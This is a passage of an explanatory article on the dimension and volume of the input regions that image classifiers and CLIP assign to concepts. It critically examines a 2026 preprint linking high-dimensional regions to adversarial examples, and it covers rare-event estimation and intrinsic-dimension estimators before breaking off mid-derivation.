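# The volume of high-dimensional concept regions and the inputs machines assign to concepts that humans would not

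## Concept regions and the argument in outline

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, but it returns probabilities for any image, even television static. The concept region of "cat" is the set of all possible images to which the network gives a high cat probability. It contains many cat photographs, but also a great many images in which no person would see a cat. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how large such regions are, how much of them people would recognise, and whether their size explains why a change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli gave the fullest version of the argument that size explains this weakness in a preprint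 of March 2026.

### Images as points

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its levels of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Scaling each number to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness) and treating it as a position along its own axis makes the image a single point in a cube with 3,072 axes. This cube is the input space, and the number of its axes is the ambient dimension, D. Distance works much as it does in an ordinary cube: the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If each pixel value can take the usual 256 levels, the cube contains 256³⁰⁷² different images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like static.

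Most of the measurements concern two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of the small size just described, divided into six classes of animal and four of vehicle. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which raises D to 150,528.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, so any phrase can serve as the concept, such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they tried a string of random letters and found inputs that CLIP confidently matched to it.

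### The definition of a concept region

A classifier for K classes turns an input x into K probabilities, p₁(x) to p_K(x), which add up to 1. Choose a threshold τ. The concept region of class k is then

S_k = { x in the input space : p_k(x) > τ }.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli set the threshold τ at 0.9 in their main experiments and at 0.8 for ImageNet. Even the 0.8 threshold excludes many ordinary photographs of an object from the object's region when the network has been hardened against small perturbations. Such networks tend to have low confidence, and on ImageNet they assign the right class a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent even when they classify a photograph correctly. With any threshold of one half or more, no image can lie in two regions of the same classifier, and an image lies in no region if no class reaches the threshold.

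A classifier of this kind has no "none of these" output. It can only spread its probability over several classes, and ordinary training does little to make it do so for static. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such classifiers learn to tell object classes apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects.

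The 2026 preprint calls a concept region a "perceptual manifold", and *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "class manifold". Both names can mislead, because a manifold in mathematics is typically something like a curve or a curved surface, whereas a concept region is a solid body. The network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so every point inside the region has a small ball of points around it that also belong to the region. Strictly speaking, every non-empty concept region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however thin it is.

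The relevant dimension for the argument is the region's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which it extends appreciably. A sheet of paper is strictly a three-dimensional solid, but for most purposes it has two dimensions. Different ways of defining "appreciably" can give different numbers.

The corresponding human region is the set of all inputs that people would confidently assign to the same concept. No one has measured it in full. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli use natural images (photographs from a dataset) as a stand-in for it.

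### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a different answer. In symbols, for an image x, a wrong label l and a classifier f, they searched for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with x + r still inside the cube,

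where ‖r‖ is the length of the change. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so they settled for an approximate numerical search. It succeeded for every image they tried, on every network, with changes that people could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, they turned a set of randomly chosen photographs into "ostriches" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

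The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that is built to make the network give the wrong output. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Hacking the Brain With Adversarial Images*, a classifier labelled the original "panda" with about 60 per cent confidence. After someone added a faint pattern that looks like noise, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

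The pattern looks like noise but affects the network far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on images of handwritten digits. A searched-for change with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel value reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and an attacker can compute a harmful direction from the network itself. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast method for doing this. It works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the network's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times and pull the image back whenever it strays too far from the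 original.

Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal any of this, so researchers also report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. The most common limit applies to the change in each pixel value separately. For ImageNet it is usually 4/255, or four of the 256 brightness levels. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

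An undefended standard network does very badly on this measure. One that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined classifies 76.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and none under attack. Reznik and colleagues list four of the stronger defended networks, tested on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack, the best network's accuracy falls from 79.7 to 62.3 per cent, and the weakest's from 71.0 to 42.2 per cent. The weakest scored 46.5 per cent against a simpler attack of 100 repeated steps, so such figures are best read as upper limits that a better attack could lower.

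The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average error L small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst nearby error small:

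minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label and Δ the set of changes within the budget. In practice the two halves alternate. For each batch of images, a short attack finds damaging changes δ, and the training step then adjusts θ so that the altered images get their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Some of the networks in the 2026 preprint exceed 70 per cent under AutoAttack, so there has been real progress over the years, but a large part of the test set still fails.

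Robust accuracy also concerns only the close surroundings of photographs, so a network can do well on it while its categories differ from human ones elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Whichever label a person chose, one network in the pair had chosen the other, so the design itself lowers those networks' scores. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent.

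### The argument in five claims

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli start from almost the opposite picture, in which a region is so extensive that every image lies close to it. Their reasoning can be summarized in five claims.

1. The region that a network assigns to a concept has a very high effective dimension. For standard networks it comes close to that of the whole input space: about 3,060 out of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and more than 130,000 out of 150,528 on ImageNet.
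2. The human region for the same concept has a low dimension, of the order of 20.
3. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The machine region therefore contains exponentially many inputs that people would not assign to the concept, and these make up nearly all of it. The authors call this "exponential misalignment".
4. A region that fills so much of the input space passes close to every point in it. The "cat" region, for example, lies close to any photograph of a dog or an aeroplane.
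5. A small perturbation is therefore enough to carry an image into the region of a wrong class, and a network cannot become robust unless its regions shrink in dimension towards the human ones.

Other researchers had already attributed adversarial examples to high dimension, but they usually meant the dimension of the input space or of the data, neither of which can change once the task is chosen. The dimension of a concept region depends on how engineers train the network, so on this account the weakness could in principle be fixed.

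Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli present image classification as a small case of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and intentions. Developers can check a system on only a limited number of inputs, while the number it might meet grows exponentially with their dimension. The system has to behave well on all of them, whether it is recognising a cat or following an instruction as its author meant it. Failures of one kind can be too rare for random testing to find, yet so numerous that a deliberate search finds one near almost any starting point. The researchers hope that ideas which solve the problem for images will carry over to AI systems in general, but their experiments do not test this.

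### Measurements and inferences

The researchers measured the high dimension of machine regions using generated images. They start from random static and adjust the pixels step by step until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images. Some of the estimates are still rising at that sample size, so the researchers treat those estimates as lower bounds. Fort and colleagues had used a different method in 2022 to find that the regions of a CIFAR-10 network have more than 3,000 dimensions.

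The figure of about 20 on the human side was also measured, but on photographs. Applying it to everything people would accept as a cat is an inference.

The claim that regions lie close falls somewhere in between. The authors measured how far their search travelled from its starting point, either a photograph or static, before it reached a region. The true shortest distance cannot be longer than the one the search found. Their explanation, that regions lie close because they have so many dimensions, comes from a simplified geometric model in which the region is a filled ellipsoid.

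The evidence for the link with robustness is a correlation. Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and those regions lay further from random points. The authors infer from this pattern that high dimension causes the vulnerability and that no network can become robust without reducing that dimension. This seems to conflict with the 2022 results, in which Fort and colleagues associated higher dimension with better and more robust networks, but they measured robustness to corrupted data rather than to an attacker.

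Volume, the remaining quantity, was not measured directly. Nearly all the samples examined from the regions resemble static; the exceptions are a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer from the most robust networks. But the claim that the alien inputs exponentially outnumber the familiar ones is based on the estimated dimensions and a general rule about how volume grows.

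## How volume depends on dimension

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, infer the number of inputs in a concept region from its dimension, using the rule that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The rule holds for shapes that stay equally wide as dimensions are added. In a space with thousands of axes, even slight differences in width can outweigh the effect of dimension.

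### Dimension and width

A square of side s has area s², a cube has volume s³, and a cube in d dimensions has volume sᵈ. Each added dimension multiplies the volume by s, so the volume doubles if s is 2 and halves if s is one half. The input space is a cube of side 1, so any smaller cube lined up with its axes has a side below 1, and its volume shrinks as the dimension rises.

| Side of the cube | Volume in 20 dimensions | Volume in 3,072 dimensions |
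|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁹²⁵ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10⁻¹⁴¹ |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

In an input space with 3,072 dimensions, a cube only one per cent narrower than the space fills about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of it. To fill half the space, the cube would need a side 0.99977 times as long as the space's. One can therefore infer very little about a region's volume share (the fraction of the input space it occupies) from its number of dimensions unless one also knows its width very precisely.

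The preprint's two dimension estimates do not give that width. The participation ratio, a count of the directions in which samples vary appreciably, divides one measure of their spread by another. The two-nearest-neighbour dimension depends on the ratio between two distances. Shrinking a region to a hundredth of its width in every direction would therefore leave both estimates unchanged but reduce the volume by a factor of 10⁶¹⁴⁴.

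If a network's concept regions do not overlap, they cannot all fill most of image space, even if they all have nearly the full dimension. A CIFAR-10 network has ten regions, and at a threshold of 0.9 no two of them overlap. Their shares of the space add up to at most 1, so the average region fills at most a tenth of it. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth. Salvatore and colleagues write that a region of 3,060 dimensions "fills up nearly all of image space", which might be true of one region but not of all ten.

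### Counting inputs at a fixed resolution

Volume also can't be used to compare sets of different dimension. A sheet with no thickness has an area but no volume, and a flat 20-dimensional set likewise has zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. If the set is given a thickness t in each of the other 3,052 directions, its volume is its 20-dimensional size multiplied by t³⁰⁵², which shrinks to zero as t does. A perfectly flat set of 3,060 dimensions would have zero volume for the same reason.

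The way round this is to count. Choose a distance r below which two inputs count as the same, and ask how many different inputs the set contains. The usual mathematical tool is the covering number N(A, r), the smallest number of balls of radius r that together cover the set A. For a ball of radius R in d dimensions,

(R/r)ᵈ ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ.

In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has (r/R)ᵈ of the volume of a ball of radius R, so covering the large ball takes at least (R/r)ᵈ small ones. The number needed therefore grows exponentially with d, provided that the set being covered is wider than r in all d directions.

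Cubes make the arithmetic easier. Suppose the human region is a 20-dimensional cube of side 1, the machine region is a 3,060-dimensional cube of side 1, and two inputs count as different when they fall in different cells of side 0.1. The human region then contains 10²⁰ different inputs and the machine region 10³⁰⁶⁰. With cells of side 0.5, the numbers drop to about a million and 10⁹²¹. The choice of r, here the side of a cell, changes the exponents a great deal, but even with the coarser cells the machine region contains about 10⁹¹⁵ times as many inputs as the human region.

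This changes if most of the directions are narrow. Suppose a box has 20 sides of length 1 and 3,052 sides of length 0.05. With cells of side 0.1, the box is one cell thick in every narrow direction, so it contains 10²⁰ different inputs, as many as the flat 20-dimensional cube. With cells of side 0.01, it contains about 10²¹⁷³, while the flat cube contains 10⁴⁰. Whether such a region counts as exponentially larger therefore depends on the resolution. No single choice is correct. The resolution could be the smallest difference that people notice, one brightness level, or the size of perturbation that an attacker may use. The preprint does not specify one.

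### Thin regions

In an informal online review that was not peer reviewed, a critic of the preprint objects that the researchers treat dimension as if it measured volume. A set can have full dimension and pass close to every image while occupying almost no volume. The critic's examples are thin tubes winding through the space and a cloud of scattered dust. The critic guesses that the regions do have a lot of volume, but probably less than the dimension estimates suggest, and that nobody checked.

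The images whose first pixel value lies extremely close to 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on up to 0.975 form such a set. They make up 20 parallel sheets that cut across the cube. If each sheet is 10⁻¹² thick, their total volume is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and thinner sheets would make it smaller. Yet any image can be moved onto a sheet by changing one of its 3,072 numbers by at most 0.025, which is less than seven of the 256 brightness levels. A participation ratio computed from these sheets would be close to 3,072.

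In some of the earliest work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the low-probability pockets containing them might still be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, extended the comparison by imagining a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so random tests would almost certainly find no errors, even though every number the classifier gets right has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They then asked why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

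A network could not learn exactly that rule, because every point in a concept region is surrounded by a small ball that also lies in the region. If the network's confidence changes by at most L per unit of distance, the ball around an input with confidence 0.95 has a radius of at least 0.05/L. The region therefore cannot be infinitely fine dust, but it could still consist of thin sheets, since L can be large. Adversarial examples suggest that confidence can change steeply.

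Closeness gives a better reply to the objection than dimension does. Suppose that at least half of the points in the cube lie within a distance δ of the region. Cover the region with N balls of radius r, then enlarge each ball to radius r + δ. The enlarged balls contain all the points within δ of the region, so together they must have a volume of at least one half:

N(region, r) ≥ ½ ÷ (volume of a ball of radius r + δ).

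In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 5 has a volume of about 10⁻¹³¹⁸. A region that comes within distance 4 of half the cube therefore contains at least about 10¹³¹⁸ inputs separated by distances of 1 or more. A distance of 1, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than five brightness levels. So if the regions do lie that close to most images, they contain an enormous number of distinguishable inputs, even if their volume is tiny.

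High dimension alone does not guarantee a large volume. A million separate points scattered at random through the cube have no volume, and a million balls are enough to cover them. Yet their participation ratio would be about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 reported for a standard network. Unlike the sheets, these points are far from most images, so measuring distance would distinguish them from a region that runs through the whole space.

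### The ellipsoid in the preprint

Salvatore and colleagues do not give the volume of a concept region in their preprint, but they come closest in the caption to a simulation. They model the region as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with a separate radius along each axis. They draw the radii at random between 6 and 30, which they say makes the volume of the full 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid roughly equal to the estimated volume of a standard network's region. The calculation below uses their range but is not their result.

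The volume of an ellipsoid in D dimensions is

V = π^(D/2) / (D/2)! × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_D,

where r₁ to r_D are its radii and D is even. For D = 3,072 it is easiest to add up logarithms to base 10:

- The factor π¹⁵³⁶/1536!, which is the volume of a ball of radius 1, contributes −3,465.6.
- A radius drawn evenly between 6 and 30 has an average logarithm of 1.2176, so 3,072 of them contribute 3,740.4.
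- The sum is 274.8, which makes the volume roughly 10²⁷⁵. Another random draw would typically move the exponent by about ten.

The region has to fit inside a cube of volume 1, and some of the radii are too long to fit, whatever the other radii are. The cube's longest diagonal is √3072, or about 55.4, so no ellipsoid inside it can have a radius above 27.7. Nearly a tenth of the radii drawn between 6 and 30 are longer than that.

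The paper's "principal axes" appear to be radii rather than full widths. The squared distance of about 50 reported for the same ellipsoid fits radii of 6 to 30, whereas radii half as long would give a value nearer 200. Halving the radii would also reduce the volume from 10²⁷⁵ to 10⁻⁶⁵⁰, a change of 925 orders of magnitude, so the volume estimate is of little use without very accurate widths.

The range probably comes from the covariance matrix of the samples, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. A filled ellipsoid with radius r along an axis has variance r²/(D + 2) along that axis. For standard networks, the measured variances cluster around 0.1, which corresponds to a radius of about 17.5, close to the middle of the range.

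Estimating volume from a covariance ellipsoid fails even for the input space as a whole. Images drawn uniformly from the cube have a variance of 1/12 in every direction. The ball with the same variances has a radius of 16.0 and a volume of about 10²³⁴, whereas the cube's volume is exactly 1. Of all solid shapes with a given covariance, an ellipsoid has the largest volume. A cube gets much of its spread from corners that extend far from the center but contain relatively little volume, and a shape with gaps or hollows may have far less volume still. A covariance ellipsoid therefore gives at most an upper limit on the volume, and here that limit is too far above 1 to be useful. The limit also assumes that the samples are spread evenly over the region, which a gradient search does not ensure.

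The "estimated volume" in the caption therefore cannot be evidence that the regions are large, although the measured dimensions are unaffected.

### Estimating very small volume shares

A region's volume share is the probability that a completely random image falls inside it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a more general problem, which they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution. The volume share of the "cat" region is the case where the distribution is uniform over the cube and the property is a "cat" probability above 0.9.

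The obvious way to estimate a region's volume is to draw n random images and count how many fall in the region. As Wu and Hilton point out, the count is almost always zero if the true probability p is far below 1/n, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/p. The test would still be worth doing, because it would show whether the "cat" region of a standard network fills several per cent of the space or less than a millionth, and a million plain evaluations take much less computation than the million gradient searches that Salvatore and colleagues ran.

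Much smaller shares call for multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. For a concept region it would work like this:

1. Draw several thousand random images and rank them by the network's "cat" probability.
2. Keep the better half, and note the probability that separates it from the rest.
3. Copy the survivors to restore the original number, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the noted level.
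4. Repeat until the level reaches 0.9, and multiply the fractions that survived.

A hundred such halvings reach a share of about 10⁻³⁰, and about a thousand reach 10⁻³⁰⁰. With 10,000 images at each stage, the random error in a share of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would ideally be only about a third of its value. Step 3 is the difficult one, because the copies have to spread through everything above the current level. They may miss most of that set if it consists of separate pieces or narrow passages, so the thin shapes the critic has in mind are the hardest to measure.

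Webb and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted splitting to neural networks and reported accurate estimates for very rare events. They chose it over importance sampling, which draws more samples where the event is likely and then corrects for the bias, because importance sampling works poorly in high dimensions. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) describes a way to make importance sampling work in high dimensions when the inputs follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The method concentrates on the area around one especially important point in the rare set. Under a uniform distribution, every image is equally likely, so there may be no such point.

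The most recent work on language models deals with far larger probabilities than these. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to a model's activations and estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Rival methods that searched through possible inputs often found no example and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting has no systematic error in the ideal case, but their version relies on an approximation of how activations are distributed, and errors in that approximation carry over into the estimate. For images drawn evenly from a cube, the distribution is known exactly, so this problem would not arise.

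Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, have come closest to measuring volume shares directly. They adapted a method that physicists use to count the states of a system at each energy. A sampler moves through the possible images, counts how often the network gives each output, and favours moves towards the outputs it has reached least often. Once it reaches all outputs equally often, how strongly it had to favour each one gives an estimate of how many images produce that output. The new version uses the network's gradients to propose moves. On black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, the estimates almost exactly matched the true counts, which the researchers could get by running through all 33.6 million possible images.

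The researchers then examined a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 28 by 28 grey-scale images with 97.8 per cent accuracy. Its output is a score, negative for "0" and positive for "1". Almost all possible images scored around −55, so the network classified them as zeros with near certainty. Real test digits scored between −20 and 12. They estimated that images scoring −20 are e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those scoring around −55, and images scoring 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. By these estimates, the "0" region fills nearly the whole input space and the "1" region fills less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of it.

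But the larger figure, e⁵⁵⁰⁰, cannot be right. It is about 10²³⁸⁹, and there are only 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images of this kind. An output rarer than the most common one by that factor would belong to less than one image, yet the sampler found images that produced it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved their combined method converges, and their sampler had not settled for a larger network. The finding that one region is vastly larger than the other is more believable than the exponents.

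A follow-up used the same kind of sampler to estimate how much of a region people would accept. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, had people give sampled images a mark from 0 to 1 for how well they fitted the class. They then computed

precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over all scores z above the threshold,

where r(z) is the average mark for images with score z and ρ(z) is the number of possible images with that score. This is the quantity that the claim about alien inputs concerns. For the simple digit network it was almost zero, and likewise for a network that separates aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 93 per cent accuracy. But there were only about 100 images for each band of scores in the CIFAR-10 test, which is too few to distinguish a precision of one in a thousand from one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

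A digit network trained with added noise did much better. Its highest-scoring images looked like noisy images, and people gave them average marks of 0.83 to 0.90. Noise spread over many pixels gives a set of images many dimensions, so a high-dimensional region need not consist mainly of things people would reject. However, the good marks apply only to the highest-scoring images. When some scores are vastly more common than others, the most common score above the threshold almost entirely determines the precision, and that score may well be barely above the threshold.

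### Volume and the chance of encounter

A volume share is a probability under the uniform distribution, and cameras do not produce uniformly random images. The chance of meeting a region in use depends on how often its members actually turn up:

P(encounter) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over the region,

where p describes the inputs that the system receives. A region might fill half of the cube with static and still play no part in an application that receives only photographs. Photographs, on the other hand, occupy next to no volume and make up nearly everything such an application sees.

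Parulekar and Liu note that a model used on a large enough scale will eventually produce even low-probability events. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per query should occur about ten times in ten billion queries, but no realistic amount of use would produce one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by accident. Someone who looks for a failure deliberately is not limited by these probabilities, because they choose the inputs. Salvatore and colleagues' gradient searches reached the chosen region for all but two combinations of CIFAR-10 network and class. Such a search needs a slope that leads to the region, and the region's share of the volume does not determine whether one exists.

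Even a very large region can be hard to hit at random from nearby. If a flat boundary lies 0.5 from an image and everything beyond it belongs to a wrong class, a step of length 0.5 straight towards the boundary changes the label. A random step of length 5 is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves only about 0.09 towards the boundary or away from it, and it crosses the boundary about 15 times in a billion. The weak effect of random noise that Szegedy and colleagues observed is therefore as consistent with a vast, solid region as with rare pockets.

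## Measuring the region a network assigns to a concept

Salvatore and colleagues based their estimate of about 3,060 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 network on images they generated with the network itself. Photographs would not show what else the region contains, and random images may never fall inside it. The researchers therefore had to search for images in the region, and their search method affects what the estimates mean.

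### Generating images that belong to a region

Each search for a member of class k has four steps:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives an image of coloured static.
2. Compute the gradient of log p_k(x), the direction in which the logarithm of the class probability rises fastest.
3. Take a small step in that direction, to x + α∇log p_k(x), where α sets the size of the step. Then clip the result, so that any pixel value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.
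4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p_k(x) reaches the threshold τ, and keep the image. Give up after a fixed number of steps.

The logarithm helps at the start, when the class probability may be tiny, because the logarithm can still have a steep slope where the probability itself is almost flat in every direction.

The researchers collected up to a million images for each class in this way. Some networks, mostly the more robust ones, needed a modified search with momentum, added noise or an automatically adjusted step size. The researchers left out networks whose defences hide the gradient, because sampling them would have taken far more computation. They then summarised each collection of images with two statistics, the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension.

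### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) starts from the covariance matrix of the images, which records how much each pixel value varies and how strongly each pair of values varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_D, are the variances of the images along D perpendicular directions. The PR is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

If the images vary in three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio (PR) is 6² ÷ (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1. The PR therefore counts the directions in which the images vary, but a direction with little variance adds less than one to the count.

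Many low-variance directions can together raise the PR substantially. A cloud of points with variance 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 3,052 has a PR of about 126. The PR also ignores curvature, so points spread evenly around a circle have a PR of 2 even though a circle is one-dimensional.

### The two-nearest-neighbour dimension

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced a measure that does handle curves, the two-nearest-neighbour dimension (2NN). For each image, let r₁ be the distance to the closest other image in the collection and r₂ the distance to the second closest, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the images are evenly spread in the neighbourhood, the closest one is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball with a radius m times smaller has m⁻ᵈ of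 the volume, so

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

Half of the ratios should therefore lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in a plane and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. A collection whose median ratio is 1.035 has an estimated dimension of ln 2 ÷ ln 1.035, or about 20. The method uses all the ratios instead of only the median. It sorts them and plots −ln(1 − i/N) against ln μ, where μ is the i-th smallest of the N ratios. The slope of the best straight line through the origin is the estimate of d.

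Using 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to remove the edges, and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. A few outliers can distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional test set with some very distant points, the estimate was 6, and it rose to 22 when the researchers dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios. The formula in the 2026 preprint leaves out only the last point.

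In thousands of dimensions the neighbourhood is no longer evenly filled. Two random static images of CIFAR-10 size are typically 22.6 apart, and even among a million such images, the closest one to any given image is about 21.5 away. A ball of that radius extends far beyond the cube of possible images, and nearly all of it is empty. The ratios are therefore larger than the formula predicts, which makes the estimated dimension too low. Filling the neighbourhoods evenly would take a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension.

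Other papers also report that estimates of intrinsic dimension become unreliable when the dimension is high relative to the number of points. According to *Scikit-dimension* (2021), this begins when the dimension is much larger than the natural logarithm of the number of points, which is about 14 for a million points. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) reports that no method then available was accurate when a local patch held fewer points than the data had dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested the 2NN estimator on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. The estimates were too low, and the error grew with the true dimension, while the dimension of the surrounding space made little difference.

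Salvatore and colleagues treat their 2NN estimates for concept regions as lower bounds. When they recomputed 2NN on smaller subsets of their collections, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images and showed no sign of levelling off.

The estimator can also overestimate the dimension when the points carry a little noise. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. 2NN gave the correct dimension of 2 when it used about 1,000 of the points, but the estimate rose with more points because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to matter. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), the estimate for a one-dimensional shape with noise in a 32-dimensional space was 18.7. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics*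 (2026) explains that with such noise the estimate approaches the full number of features as the sample grows, and that the dimension of interest appears only at intermediate scales.

The 2NN figure is therefore a lower bound on the number of directions in which the samples vary even slightly, but the region may be wide in fewer directions than that. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) develops versions that use more distant neighbours. These are more robust to noise and show how the estimate changes with scale.

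### The reported dimensions

For CIFAR-10, the PR of about 3,060 is for a standard WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, whose 2NN was at least 500. For ImageNet, the PR of more than 130,000 is for nine classes of ResNet-50, another standard network. Salvatore and colleagues did not compute the 2NN for ResNet-50 because the searches take so much computation at that image size.

For CLIP, cosine similarity replaces the class probability. The model turns the image and the description into vectors, whose cosine similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. Salvatore and colleagues define the region of a description as all images whose similarity to the description is at least 0.6.

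Real photographs score far below the 0.6 threshold. A photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a short description that fits it, such as "an image of a cat", and random static scores about 0.25 against the same description. The researchers chose 0.6 so that static would not count as a match by default, but this threshold also excludes the cat photographs. When people use CLIP as a classifier, it picks the best-matching description from a list, so a photograph that scores 0.3 can still be labeled "cat" while lying far outside the "cat" region. The region at 0.6 lies entirely inside the region at any lower threshold, so choosing a strict threshold cannot have exaggerated the region's volume. However, the region hardly overlaps, if at all, with the set of photographs it is compared to.

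In one experiment the researchers restricted the search to 32 by 32 pixel images, which they enlarged before passing them to CLIP. The PR was 2,650 and the 2NN at least 412 for "a photo of a cat", compared with 2,652 and at least 420 for "a photo of a truck". At CLIP's normal input size of 224 by 224 pixels, they used descriptions of scenes, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and found a PR above 135,000 and a 2NN of at least 3,450.

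Salvatore and colleagues included the string of random letters to test whether the high dimension came from the richness of the concept. It did not, because the string gave the same dimensions as the real descriptions, to within statistical error. Two explanations remain. CLIP may respond to patterns that have so little to do with meaning that it can match some form of static to any text. Or the measurement may return roughly the same number whatever the region looks like.

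### What static alone would give

One way to test the second explanation is to work out both statistics for a million images of pure static, with no network involved.

Suppose each of the D pixel values varies independently with variance σ². The true covariance matrix then has σ² along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and its PR is exactly D. In a sample of N images, however, the other entries are only approximately zero, with a typical size of σ²/√N. The eigenvalues still add up to about Dσ². Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix, which is about

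Dσ⁴ + D²σ⁴/N.

Dividing (Dσ²)² by this sum gives

PR ≈ DN/(D + N).

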